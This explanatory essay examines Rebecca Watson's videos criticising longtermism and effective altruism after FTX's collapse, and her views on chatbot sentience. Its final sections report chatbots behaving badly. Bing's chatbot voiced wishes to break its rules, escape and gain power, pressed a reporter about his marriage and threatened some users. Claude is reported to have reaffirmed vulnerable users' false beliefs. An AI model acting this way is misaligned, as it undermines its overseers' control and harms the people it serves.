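# Rebecca Watson on Longtermism, Effective Altruism and AI Risk

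## Who Rebecca Watson is and which ideas she criticises

Rebecca Watson is an American science commentator. She founded the website Skepchick in 2005, co-hosted the podcast *The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe* for almost nine years, and now makes short video essays for YouTube. Some of her videos discuss effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of helping others, and longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Others discuss chatbots and the fear of powerful AI. She comments on these debates as an outsider. In December 2022, a month after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, she told her viewers that effective altruism and longtermism had both seemed like good ideas to her, but that she now thought they could be dangerous.

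### From Skepchick to YouTube

Watson came out of the skeptic movement, the network of writers, podcasts and groups that test paranormal, medical and scientific claims against evidence. In 2004 two friends in Boston asked her to officiate at their wedding, and she joined the web forum of James Randi, a magician famous for exposing psychics, to ask how an atheist would do that. She tells the story in *The Skepchick Network is Dead and I Killed It*, a video she posted on Skepchick in January 2023. The forum led her to Randi's conference in Las Vegas, where she was one of a handful of women. She and some of the other women made a pin-up calendar to pay for more women to attend, and she registered Skepchick.org to sell it.

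The shop became a monthly e-zine, then a blog. By about 2012 it was a network with dozens of writers and sister sites for teenagers, artists, parents, teachers, disabled skeptics and LGBT readers, plus editions in Sweden, Norway, Spain and Mexico. According to Skepchick's *About Us* page, Watson started the site to discuss science and skepticism from a woman's perspective, and its writers later also covered progressive politics, feminism and social justice.

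In a 2011 video, Watson talked about an atheist convention where she had spoken on the sexual objectification of women. She mentioned that a man had followed her into a hotel elevator at four in the morning and invited her to his room, and she added, "Guys, don't do that." The biologist Richard Dawkins mocked her complaint by comparing it with the suffering of women in Muslim countries, and a long campaign of threats and abuse against Watson followed. The dispute, known as "Elevatorgate", divided skeptics and atheists over whether feminism belonged in their movement, and it made Watson one of the best-known people who thought it did.

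That history shows in her choice of targets. Looking back in 2023, she was proud that skeptics' conferences had started to discuss anti-abortion talking points and racist tropes about IQ alongside psychics and Bigfoot. Someone with those concerns will notice when people who speak in the name of reason talk about passing on intelligent genes, as some of the people in her FTX video do.

She stayed on *The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe* for three years after the dispute. The show had a few hundred listeners when she joined in 2006 and more than 150,000 a week when her last episode came out on 27 December 2014. In her farewell post on Skepchick, *Why I’ve Left SGU*, she wrote that a group of mostly "male supremacists" had been demanding her dismissal all that time, and that they were the main reason she had stayed. She left because nine years of the same weekly job had worn her down, it paid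 badly, and she had no control over the company.

In January 2023, Watson shut every site in the blog network except Skepchick, where she now posts alone. By her account, Google had closed the feed reader that brought people to independent sites, Facebook was keeping its users on Facebook, advertising no longer covered the $600 monthly server bill, and the threats had spread from her to her writers. Her YouTube channel has done better. It had 245,000 subscribers and 39.6 million views on 9 February 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *Rebecca Watson*, and has since passed 260,000 subscribers.

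### How she works

Watson usually picks a news story, writes a script about it, films herself delivering it, and posts the video on Skepchick with a transcript full of links underneath. Recent transcripts take six to eight minutes to read. In *Christian Conman Jim Bakker is Dead*, Watson (2026) told her audience in October 2026 that she takes no sponsorships and depends mostly on Patreon, a site where supporters make regular payments to creators. Patrons sometimes supply the topic too. The FTX video began when a patron called Thomas asked which of her beliefs from a year earlier she was no longer sure about.

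Watson jokes frequently, often in the same sentence as she states facts, so it takes some care to tell which statements she means seriously. In the Bakker video, she wishes that an exploding puppet had killed the televangelist sixty years ago, and a few paragraphs later she explains how he spent $279,000 of his viewers' donations on buying a woman's silence. But when she says that longtermist ideas might endanger all of humanity, she immediately adds that she isn't exaggerating.

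Three of her videos bear directly on AI and longtermism:

- June 2022: Skepchick's *Is Google’s AI Sentient?*, on a Google engineer who had told the *Washington Post* that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it had the capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain.
- December 2022: Skepchick's *How Reasonable Philosophies Led to FTX’s Crypto Scam Collapsing*, her main piece on effective altruism and longtermism.
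- February 2023: Skepchick's *What’s ACTUALLY Scary about Bing’s “Artificial Intelligence”* (2023), on a *New York Times* reporter's unsettling conversation with Microsoft's new search chatbot.

Watson has kept publishing since then, and said in *Meet the Fake Redditors Who Make You Hate Women* (2026) that hers "remains a channel focused on critical thinking". *You're Wrong About the History of the Vibrator* (20 November 2026) debunks a popular myth about Victorian doctors. The three videos above date from 2022 and early 2023. The philosophy has changed slowly, so their age matters mainly for what Watson says in them about chatbots.

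Watson says in the LaMDA video that she is neither a philosopher nor an artificial intelligence expert (her degree is in communications), and in the FTX video that she had only recently learned the word "longtermism". It would be unfair to judge her scripts by the standards of journal articles. But she makes claims about what certain philosophical views imply, and checking those claims requires stating the views more exactly than a seven-minute video can.

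### Effective altruism, utilitarianism and the ideas around them

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of its founders, said in a 2020 talk at Harvard that its central question is how we can use our time and money to do as much good as possible. He also co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity; the Centre for Effective Altruism; and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, the three have moved more than $200 million to effective charities. Watson describes EA as evaluating our charity critically so that our resources do the most good, a description most of its members would accept. Her example is research, which she had covered in an earlier video, suggesting that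 the best way to get people out of poverty is to give them money.

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. It counts everyone's wellbeing equally and requires the best available result, not merely a good one. Watson calls it the philosophy of maximising happiness, which is roughly right. The version she says she holds is much weaker: an act is moral if it increases happiness and wellbeing in her and in others. A person who gives $50 to a food bank passes that test, but a strict utilitarian would ask what else the $50 could have done. Effective altruism does not require utilitarianism. Someone can look for the best use of a donation and also believe that theft is wrong no matter how well the thief spends the money.

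When nobody knows how an action will turn out, effective altruists often compare options by expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. For outcomes worth $v_1, v_2, \dots, v_n$ with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n$,

$$EV = p_1v_1 + p_2v_2 + \dots + p_nv_n.$$

Suppose one programme will certainly save 100 lives, and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million and otherwise saves no one. The first has an expected value of 100 lives and the second 1,000, so choosing by expected value means choosing the second, even though it will fail 999 times out of 1,000. Many people find this hard to accept, at least when the probabilities are very small. Watson never uses the term "expected value" in the FTX video, but the reasoning she objects to depends on the concept.

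An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, which an asteroid strike could cause, or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. The second kind includes disasters that leave survivors, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Watson has felt this worry herself. She writes in the FTX transcript on Skepchick that she always looked forward to humans settling other planets, so that one meteor couldn't wipe us out.

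Much of the early argument about AI as an existential risk came from the rationalist community, the people and institutions that grew up around the website LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and AI. Its membership overlaps with that of effective altruism, but the two are distinct, and an effective altruist who cares about malaria may never have read Yudkowsky. Outsiders often know the rationalists for Roko's basilisk, which LessWrong's page on the subject describes as a 2010 thought experiment about a future AI with an incentive to torture people who imagined it but did not help to build it. *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, written by a member of the community for Asterisk, describes the community as closely knit, "remarkably functional" as a whole, and often hostile to outsiders.

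### MacAskill's argument and its stronger cousin

MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, his book arguing for longtermism, in August 2022, four months before Watson's FTX video. 80,000 Hours (2022) marked the release with a long interview about the arguments for and against longtermism.

1. Future people matter. If a hiker leaves broken glass on a path and a child cuts her foot on it, the injury is just as bad whether it happens next week or in a hundred years, when the child is someone not yet born.
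2. There could be very many of them. Humans have been around for roughly 300,000 years, and a typical mammal species lasts about a million. If we managed the remaining 700,000 years with a steady population of eight billion and lives of about 70 years, some 80 trillion people would still be to come, or 10,000 for every person alive today.
3. We can affect their lives. We might prevent a catastrophe that would end the species, or leave behind a better or worse climate, or shape laws and values that last for centuries.

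From these MacAskill concludes that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time.

Few people reject the first premise outright, but it doesn't distinguish between harming someone who will exist and failing to bring a happy person into existence. A philosopher who thinks we owe nothing to merely possible people can agree about the broken glass and still deny that 80 trillion unlived lives would be a loss on the same scale as 80 trillion deaths. The second premise is only that the number *could* be very large, which is hard to deny. Most of the practical doubt concerns the third. It is easy to believe that our actions will have effects in the year 3000, but much harder to say which actions will have good ones. Preventing extinction is the longtermists' favourite example partly because extinction is permanent, which removes some of this doubt.

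The conclusion that the long-run future is *a* key priority is also modest, since a person can accept it while giving half her donations to malaria nets. Strong longtermism is the stricter view that effects on the far future matter most in the most important choices we face today. Hilary Greaves, also a philosopher, and MacAskill defend it in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the source of the huge population figure in Watson's FTX video. They argue that an option in those choices can be close to the best overall only if it is close to the best for the far future.

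The step from the modest view to the strong one is to multiply the 80 trillion people by a change in the probability of extinction. An action that lowered that probability by one in a million would have an expected value of 80 million lives, more than any malaria charity could save. Each part of this calculation is open to challenge. One has to count people who never come to exist as losses, trust expected value when the probabilities are tiny, and have some reason to believe the one-in-a-million figure. The three premises above don't settle any of this, so someone can accept all three and still reject this step.

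People, including MacAskill, use "longtermism" for both views. The Mindscape podcast episode *William MacAskill on Maximizing Good in the Present and Future* defines it as the idea that we should put "substantial effort" into influencing the long-term future for the better. In *Effective Altruism*, a recording of the 2020 Harvard talk, MacAskill says that if we want to do the most good, we should focus on the changes to society that do most to improve the very long run. That is nearly strong longtermism, but he calls it just "longtermism". He knew the distinction, since his interview with Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, has a separate section on the case for *strong* longtermism.

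Watson defines longtermism as the view that we should prioritise humanity's future. Her definition falls somewhere between the two, and she remarks that people understand the word differently. The longtermism she used to find appealing, which included settlements on other planets, was the mild kind. She is alarmed by the people who take the idea "very, very seriously" and let the far future outweigh everything else. Even if her objections to them succeed, they don't count against a government that spends a little more on preventing pandemics for the sake of its citizens' great-grandchildren.

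## Her argument that three reasonable ideas become dangerous together

Watson opens her FTX video by calling effective altruism, utilitarianism and longtermism reasonable. She objects to people who hold all three at once and put no limit on any of them. FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried was one of them, and she says the combination led him to scam people out of billions of dollars. She adds that this was about the least awful outcome it could have had.

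In the Skepchick transcript, her argument runs roughly like this:

1. A fully committed effective altruist spends everything on the single best way of doing good.
2. For a utilitarian, that is whichever way adds most to total happiness.
3. The future could contain "gazillions" of people living across the universe, with their minds uploaded to computers so that in theory they never die. Their happiness would outweigh anything we could put on the other side of the scale.
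4. So the best thing anyone can do today is to help that future come about.

She says that if all this is right, the life of a billionaire who is trying to put humans on Mars is worth more than that of a poor, elderly woman in a Mumbai slum. It would also be fine to cheat a few million people if the money went towards preventing a pandemic that might kill everyone. Someone could justify genocide, because the population of Africa is tiny compared with $10^{45}$ future people.

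Watson's first step describes people who accept strict utilitarianism's demand to give everything. Most effective altruists would not recognise themselves in it, since they usually pledge to give away part of their income. But Bankman-Fried was plausibly one of the people she describes. His mother, the law professor Barbara Fried, called him a take-no-prisoners utilitarian in the acknowledgements of a book she published in 2020.

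### Where the enormous number comes from

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, list six scenarios for the size of the future, which they took from Newberry, in *How many lives does the future hold*. In the smallest, humans stay on Earth for a million years at ten billion lives per century, which makes $10^{14}$ lives. The largest is the source of Watson's figure. Civilisation fills the Milky Way for $10^{11}$ centuries, much of the population is digital, and each century has room for $10^{34}$ lives. (These are ordinary successive lives. The people who "might live forever" are Watson's addition.)

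Suppose some project has a one in $10^{30}$ chance of securing the largest future. Its expected value is

$$10^{45} \times 10^{-30} = 10^{15}$$

lives, which is more than 100,000 times the number of people alive today. A chance of one in $10^{30}$ is much smaller than the chance of winning the Powerball jackpot three times running with a single ticket each time. Nobody could measure it or tell it apart from zero, yet on this calculation the project beats saving every human on Earth. "They win every time," Watson says of the future people, and if we multiply like this, they do.

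Greaves and MacAskill base their case on a main estimate of $10^{24}$ expected future lives rather than $10^{45}$, and they repeat their calculations with $10^{18}$ and $10^{14}$ for readers who distrust speculation about space and digital minds. Using $10^{24}$, which they call a minimum, doesn't mean rejecting the larger number. Even a one in $10^{21}$ chance of the digital Milky Way scenario would by itself give $10^{24}$ expected lives.

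Their benchmark is the malaria net, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They compare it with what $100 might do for the far future:

| What the $100 pays for | Lives gained if we expect $10^{24}$ | If we expect $10^{18}$ | If we expect $10^{14}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's survey of large asteroids, completed work | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
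| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

So the argument still has some force without the galaxy and the digital people. But in the last column, malaria nets outperform everything that remains to be done except work on AI, and the AI figures are guesses. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that a billion dollars would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. They admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for this.

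The table also shows that Watson is wrong about what longtermists want to fund. She lists space travel, artificial intelligence, quantum computing and body augmentation. Greaves and MacAskill mostly want to protect people from deadly threats, and they consider advanced AI one of them.

They call the worry about tiny probabilities one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail. Their first reply is that the relevant chances aren't all that tiny. By their figures, spending a billion dollars on AI safety has a one in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe, and people wear cycle helmets for a smaller chance of benefit. They are less confident about an individual who gives $10,000, whose chance is more like one in ten billion. Their second reply is that refusing to gamble on long odds has its own problems. Swapping a certain large benefit for a gamble with slightly worse odds and a vastly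 better prize looks like a good trade, and so does the next swap like it. After enough of these trades, you have almost no chance of winning an astronomical prize. To avoid that, you have to turn down one of the trades, and it is hard to say which.

Where to stop is a real puzzle, but not knowing the answer is a weak reason for going all the way to one in $10^{30}$. Watson's instinct that something has gone wrong by then seems sound.

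### The billionaire and the woman in Mumbai

Watson quotes Peter Singer, the philosopher whose essay on famine inspired effective altruism, as saying that it makes no moral difference whether the person he can help is a neighbour's child or a stranger in Bengal. She thinks anyone who adds longtermism to effective altruism has to give up this principle.

Whether Watson is right depends on what she means by a life being "worth more". During an epidemic, a hospital may vaccinate its nurses first because they can then look after everyone else. That doesn't mean a nurse's life matters more than a patient's. Longtermists can say the same about the billionaire, and they do start from impartiality. *The Case for Longtermism* (Greaves, 2019) begins with the premise that all the consequences of an action matter equally, however distant in time or space. On this view, the woman in Mumbai counts as much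 as the billionaire, but he has more effect on other people.

He might also have a bad effect, since wanting to go to Mars doesn't guarantee that he will make the species safer. But if his effect is good and there is only one ambulance, the longtermist sends it to him instead of the woman.

Watson could have cited Beckstead (2013), a longtermist who followed this reasoning in print. In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, he points out that rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more, so saving a life there may have larger "ripple effects" on later generations. He writes that it now seems more plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. Beckstead later ran the FTX Foundation, Bankman-Fried's charity.

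The passage supports Watson's reading, with two qualifications. First, Beckstead is asking only which outcomes are best for the world, and he explicitly leaves aside justice and what people owe to one another. Second, other things are far from equal, because saving a life in a rich country can cost hundreds of times as much as saving one with malaria nets. A donor who accepts the passage should still send the money to the poor country unless the ripple effects are large enough to make up that difference. But that advice would change if prices did, and Watson is right that many people who came to effective altruism through Singer would be dismayed by that.

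### Limits on doing harm

On Watson's numbers, the expected benefit of killing the roughly 1.5 billion people of Africa would outweigh the deaths if the genocide raised the chance of the digital Milky Way by just over about 1.5 in $10^{36}$. But it could just as easily lower that chance, because a government capable of such a crime might next start a nuclear war or build a tyranny that lasts for thousands of years. A longtermist who calculated sensibly would therefore refuse. That refusal would still depend on a forecast, though, and most of us want to refuse genocide whatever the forecast.

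Greaves and MacAskill anticipated this objection. They claim that we ought to do what is nearly best for the far future when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, and the action breaks no serious "side-constraint". A side-constraint is a moral rule against treating people in certain ways, such as killing them, even to get a good result. Donating to an asteroid survey meets these conditions, but stealing the money for the donation would break a side-constraint.

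In a footnote they ask whether the French Revolution's long-run benefits, if it had any, would justify the guillotine. They say no, because rules against such serious wrongs are absolute or close to it, and because there is almost always another way to get a similar benefit. France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror. Watson's video doesn't mention this limit. They wrote it in June 2021, seventeen months before FTX collapsed, so MacAskill did not invent it afterwards to save face.

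A critic on her side can answer that nothing in a calculation of expected happiness makes one person's rights count for more than $10^{45}$ lives, so the longtermist has to take the limit from another moral theory and then explain why it still holds when that many lives are at stake. "Almost always another way" also allows for some cases where there is no other way. *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, raised a similar doubt after the collapse. MacAskill had written that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even when harm brings about the best outcome. The post said that any philosopher of his ability could quickly find counterexamples, and doubted that he believed the claim in that simple form.

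Utilitarians do have their own reason to be honest, because fraud tends to be discovered and to ruin whatever it was funding. That makes honesty an excellent policy, but this reasoning does little to restrain someone who is sure he won't get caught.

Watson's argument therefore succeeds against a utilitarian longtermist who accepts no limits, but not against the position Greaves and MacAskill published. She names them as the source of her number without saying that they reject the conclusion she draws from it.

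### Did philosophy cause the fraud?

FTX was once the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange. Customers deposited money to trade with, and Bankman-Fried took billions of it for Alameda, a trading firm he also controlled. FTX was a working exchange, although Watson calls it a pyramid scheme. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to Neumeister (2026), in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*.

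A jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024. He appealed, arguing in part that the jury should have heard that his investments were sound and that everyone would eventually get their money back. The appeals court rejected this in June 2026. The judges wrote that he defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return" it (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026). He applied for a presidential pardon the same week (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*, 2026). In September he asked the US Supreme Court to review his conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order (Law360, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*).

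Most customers have done better than people expected when Watson made her video. In October 2024, a court approved a bankruptcy plan that repays them in full with interest, based on the dollar value of their holdings in November 2022. Someone who kept a bitcoin on the exchange therefore gained nothing from the later recovery in its price.

The best evidence that Bankman-Fried's philosophy mattered is an interview he gave to the economist Tyler Cowen eight months before the collapse. The philosopher Avram Hiller reproduced part of it in a comment on Daily Nous. Cowen asked whether a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, caring only about expected value and not about how widely the outcomes vary. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of losing everything. Bankman-Fried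 said that, with a small caveat, he would play and keep playing.

Each round multiplies the expected value by $0.51 \times 2 = 1.02$, so a risk-neutral player never has a reason to stop. After ten rounds the expected value is up by 22%, but the chance that the player has anything left is $0.51^{10}$, or about one in 840. Hiller thought Bankman-Fried had run his business as if he were playing this game.

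That would explain reckless bets, but not lying to customers about where their money was. Hiller himself called the use of customer funds remarkably short-sighted, since a patient utilitarian could have built a steadier company and given away more. Plenty of traders with no interest in moral philosophy have made ever-larger bets with other people's money to rescue a failing firm. The appeals court said he spent customer funds on real estate, political contributions and investments, which doesn't look much like an effort to prevent human extinction either.

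Days after the collapse, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked Bankman-Fried by direct message whether "the ethics stuff" had been mostly a front. "Yeah," he replied, and added that this wasn't all of it but was a lot. Taken at face value, this suggests that he never cared about effective altruism and that Watson blames the wrong thing. But Piper had just reminded him of an earlier conversation in which he rejected doing unethical things for the greater good, and the philosopher Eden Lin, commenting on Daily Nous, thinks he was now disowning that rejection. On that reading, he was a sincere utilitarian who had only pretended to accept limits, which is the person Watson describes. Other commenters disputed Lin's account of the earlier conversation. Lin's reading fits the order of the messages better, but the judge who sentenced Bankman-Fried said he had repeatedly committed perjury, so it would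 be rash to rely much on anything he says about his own motives.

Effective altruism may have contributed even if he was faking. He was a student when MacAskill persuaded him over lunch to earn as much as he could and give it away, and the association later made him look trustworthy. After the collapse, MacAskill wrote that he was ashamed if this goodwill had "laundered fraud". He condemned any misuse of customer funds as a complete abandonment of the movement's principles, and said that "a clear-thinking EA should strongly oppose 'ends justify the means' reasoning".

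Bankman-Fried's beliefs plausibly made him comfortable with the risk of ruin, and they certainly helped his reputation. Watson's claim that they "resulted in" the fraud is stronger than the evidence supports.

### Musk, Epstein and the "hipster eugenicists"

Watson then says her mention of genocide isn't far-fetched, because longtermists have dabbled in eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by influencing who is born. Her evidence is about pronatalism, the view that people, or some people, should have more children to prevent population decline. She says Elon Musk and others like him expect to die before anyone can make them immortal, so they have lots of children instead, believing their success is in their genes. She also cites Jeffrey Epstein's plan to impregnate twenty women, and two pronatalists who tested their embryos for signs of intelligence and joked about putting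 "hipster eugenicist" on their business cards.

These people have very different connections to longtermism. Musk recommended MacAskill's book in 2022, saying it was close to his own philosophy, so calling him a sympathiser is fair. The joking couple were Malcolm and Simone Collins. After FTX fell, Simone Collins said that their conservative, pronatalist brand of longtermism now had a far better chance of taking over effective altruism. Epstein died in 2019, and nothing Watson says about him shows that he was a longtermist. His wish for the next generation to carry his own genes was nearly the opposite of impartial concern for future people.

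Longtermism alone is not a reason to prefer one's own descendants, or intelligent ones. It leads to eugenics only if you also believe that intelligence is largely inherited and that the future depends on having enough intelligent people. Some prominent longtermists have at least entertained ideas of this kind, and they would have been better examples than Epstein. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to define existential risk, included low fertility among "intellectually talented individuals" in a 2002 list of dangers, though he expected other developments to overtake it. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill worries that shrinking populations will halt technological progress, and mentions cloning scientists of Einstein's ability as one thing that could compensate.

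Effective altruists argued about the Collinses online that same November, without uniting behind them or agreeing to exclude them. One wanted nothing to do with a faction devoted to genetic improvement and birth rates in "Western Civilization", and warned that it was well funded and looking for influence. Another, a longtermist who strongly endorsed pronatalism, said that falling birth rates didn't frighten him and that raising them wasn't a particularly effective way to protect the future. A third disliked putting the question off limits. A later commenter had turned against pronatalism because more people would eat more factory-farmed animals.

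Watson has found a real overlap between these circles, but it doesn't justify her move from embryo testing to genocide. Parents who choose among their own embryos may be vain or misguided, and they may encourage ugly ideas about whose children are worth having, but they aren't killing anyone for the sake of the distant future.

### Midtermism

Even so, Watson says she hasn't drastically changed her mind. She still wants people to check whether their charity works. She still thinks we should try to increase happiness, to a moderate degree and in real situations, and she would still love to see humans spread across the stars. She has most reconsidered her own hope of uploading her mind and living forever. She says immortality might go to the very rich while everyone else dies, and she isn't sure she would want to spend eternity with Elon Musks and Sam Bankman-Frieds. In the meantime, she will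 practice what she calls "midtermism" by continuing to care about the people alive now and "the next few generations", who will have to cope with a badly damaged planet.

She doesn't say why concern should stop after a few generations, and her own example makes a cutoff hard to defend. Greaves and MacAskill point out that almost all the expected harm from climate change will fall on people not yet born, much of it after 2100. If the damaged planet matters because of the people who will live on it, it is hard to see why the sixth generation should matter less than the third.

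Watson could defend the cut-off on practical grounds. Greaves compares the next thousand years with the million or so that might follow. The later period is about a thousand times as long, so it matters more unless our average influence on a moment in it is less than a thousandth of our influence on a moment in the near future. If our predictable influence fades faster than that, someone who cares equally about everyone should still concentrate on the next few generations, because those are the people they can help. Greaves considers this the most serious objection to longtermism, and says it is the reason she doesn't believe in longtermism on some days. She gives the familiar reply that extinction is permanent. A midtermist can still agree to pay for asteroid surveys and pandemic defences, since an asteroid or a pandemic would kill people who are alive now.

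Watson ends with "Moderation in all things, and especially in philosophy and religion." Beckstead reached a similar conclusion after two chapters on tiny probabilities of enormous value. He wrote that he had found no solution to the paradox, and he recommended that we keep using our inconsistent principles, but "tastefully".

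## Her views on chatbots, machine sentience and dangerous AI

Watson made her two main videos about chatbots in June 2022 and February 2023, before and after the launch of ChatGPT. In both, she discussed news about a chatbot that appeared to have a mind of its own and told her viewers to worry about what the company behind it was doing.

### LaMDA and the meat argument

Google engineer Blake Lemoine said the chatbot LaMDA was sentient and released a transcript of conversations in which it described human emotions. Google suspended him for breaking his confidentiality agreement. In the Skepchick video, Watson is sure he is wrong about LaMDA but grants that he could be right about some other program. She says that humans are sentient and that "we are just a computer program running on meat". She argues that nothing about meat is special, so the same program could run on silicon.

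She lists this among the "basic facts", but it is disputed. Philosophers call the idea functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a rival view in "Conscious AI and biological naturalism", an article that *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with 50 commentaries. He thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive, with a metabolism to maintain and a body to regulate. People on his side point out that a computer simulation of a storm gets nobody wet. A functionalist can reply that a simulated calculation is a real calculation. Watson's premise depends on whether feeling pain is more like calculating than like raining, which nobody has settled.

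Her objections to Lemoine's evidence don't depend on the premise. He had assembled the transcript by cutting and rearranging nine conversations with two different people, and as far as Watson could tell he never released the raw dialogue. He also said he had concluded as a priest, not as a scientist, that LaMDA was a person. When the *Washington Post*'s reporter asked LaMDA whether it was a person, the answer was no. Lemoine explained that the reporter had never treated it like one and said, "So it thought you wanted it to be a robot." Watson says this explanation makes her wonder whether Lemoine is sentient.

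The explanation weakens his case more than she points out. If "yes" shows that LaMDA is a person and "no" shows only that someone asked in the wrong way, then no answer could have changed his mind. And if LaMDA gives people the answer they seem to want, that also explains his own transcript.

Steven Novella, a neurologist and Watson's former co-host on *The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe*, reached the same verdict that week in *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022), a post on the New England Skeptical Society's website. His post relies more on how the system works. LaMDA produced text only in response to input, whereas a waking brain is constantly active without prompting. LaMDA never interrupted to mention something it had been wondering about. Novella also thought its emotions were suspiciously human. Feelings that emerged by accident in a neural network would probably be strange, so odd behaviour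 that made LaMDA worse at conversation would have impressed him more.

Unlike Watson's complaint about the editing, Novella's argument would still have applied if Lemoine had published every word. But Novella saw that his own tests would stop working, since engineers could easily build a chatbot that interrupts people and has peculiar moods. By the following spring, in the NESS's *Is AI Sentient* (2023), he had concluded that no output, however convincing, can establish sentience, and that we have to know something about the process behind it.

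Novella applied this rule again in the NESS's *Richard Dawkins Discovers AI and Philosophy* (2026), after Dawkins, who had mocked Watson's elevator story in 2011, wrote that Anthropic's chatbot Claude was probably conscious. Novella still says that no language model is conscious. But he expects engineers to understand less and less of how their systems produce answers, which would make his rule harder to use, and he expects that one day we will have a system that we can't tell is conscious or not.

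### Can we set the question aside?

Watson would rather not wait for that day. She thinks the whole dispute is a distraction, because sentience is "just another gate" that people put up to avoid caring about whatever is behind it.

She wants viewers to think about surveillance instead. In 2017 Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, misunderstood a conversation between a girl and her mother and sent them cookies and a dollhouse. In 2019 police in Florida got a warrant for a user's data because an Alexa might have overheard a crime. She asks viewers to imagine an Alexa that can be their therapist, while a server logs their deepest feelings so that a company can aim advertisements at their insecurities.

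People did start using chatbots as therapists. *Your Chatbot Is a Terrible Therapist* (Craig, 2026) describes clinicians at Columbia University who are studying how these tools may reinforce harmful beliefs and endanger vulnerable users. According to Gizmodo's *The Father of Memetics Has Become a Meme About AI Psychosis*, researchers who analysed millions of chats with Claude found thousands of people a day in "severe reality distortion", with the chatbot reaffirming their false beliefs. These cases are a small share of all conversations, and the harm does not depend on whether Claude feels anything.

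So a verdict of "not sentient" shouldn't end the moral discussion. Watson goes further and says that "Rocks DO have value." She quotes an essay on Lakota thought in which stones are ancestors that see, know and want to help, and in which a relationship with AI is also a relationship with the mines that supply its materials.

Perhaps they do, but nothing can go well or badly for a rock from its own point of view. If LaMDA could suffer, Google would have had a reason not to hurt it even if no human ever found out. Lemoine drew the natural conclusion, claiming that LaMDA had interests and that people should use it only with its consent, as Rationale's *Is Richard Dawkins right about Claude?* recounts. A company can't meet that demand by protecting its users' data or cleaning up its mines.

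Watson's case for wider respect also relies on sentience. She cites research suggesting that people who see animals as "sentient beings who deserve respect" are more likely to see other humans as their equals. She says that believing a chatbot is sentient might make it more or less dangerous to us. If so, even someone who cares only about humans has a reason to want to know whether it is sentient.

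### Bing's shadow self

In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter, talked for more than two hours with the new chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which had been code-named Sydney during development. Roose asked about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of us that we hide and repress. The chatbot gave him a bland summary from the web. When he pressed it, it produced a list of wishes: to be free, powerful and alive, to break its rules, and to escape the chatbox. Roose wrote that he had trouble sleeping afterwards.

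In her Skepchick video on the conversation, Watson reads out the bland summary and pretends to be terrified by it. Then she explains the rest. Sydney was a large language model, which works out a probability for each possible next word given all the words so far:

$$P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1, w_2, \dots, w_n).$$

The program picks a likely word, or often a piece of a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Watson compares this to the predictive text on a phone. The model learned its probabilities from more or less the whole internet, which includes a great deal of science fiction about machines that want their freedom. When someone asks a machine to reveal its dark secret self, the obvious continuation comes from those stories. Her best evidence, which she takes from the newsletter writer Mike Solana, is that the chatbot suggested its makers were afraid because they had seen "other AI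 systems that became too powerful" betray their creators. No such systems existed; as Watson says, "That happens in fiction."

This explains the shadow self well, but it fits the rest of the conversation less well. Watson says Roose explicitly told the chatbot to pretend it was evil, but he had asked it to imagine having a shadow self and to answer without a filter. Later, without being asked to, it declared its love for him, told him he was unhappily married, and kept returning to the subject after he tried to change it. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger collected other exchanges in which Bing's chatbot insulted or threatened users, some of whom had asked it nothing unusual. His post, "Bing Chat is Blatantly, Aggressively Misaligned", is on the reading list for 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a 2025 video about another chatbot. Even if Watson is right about where the words came from, Hubinger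 could still be right that Microsoft had released something it didn't control.

Watson also says Sydney sounded almost exactly like ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. ELIZA looked for keywords in what the user typed and put them into a template, so "You are very helpful" became "What makes you think I am very helpful?" When Roose suggested that Sydney's makers were scared it would become too powerful and betray them, Sydney repeated his sentence with the pronouns changed.

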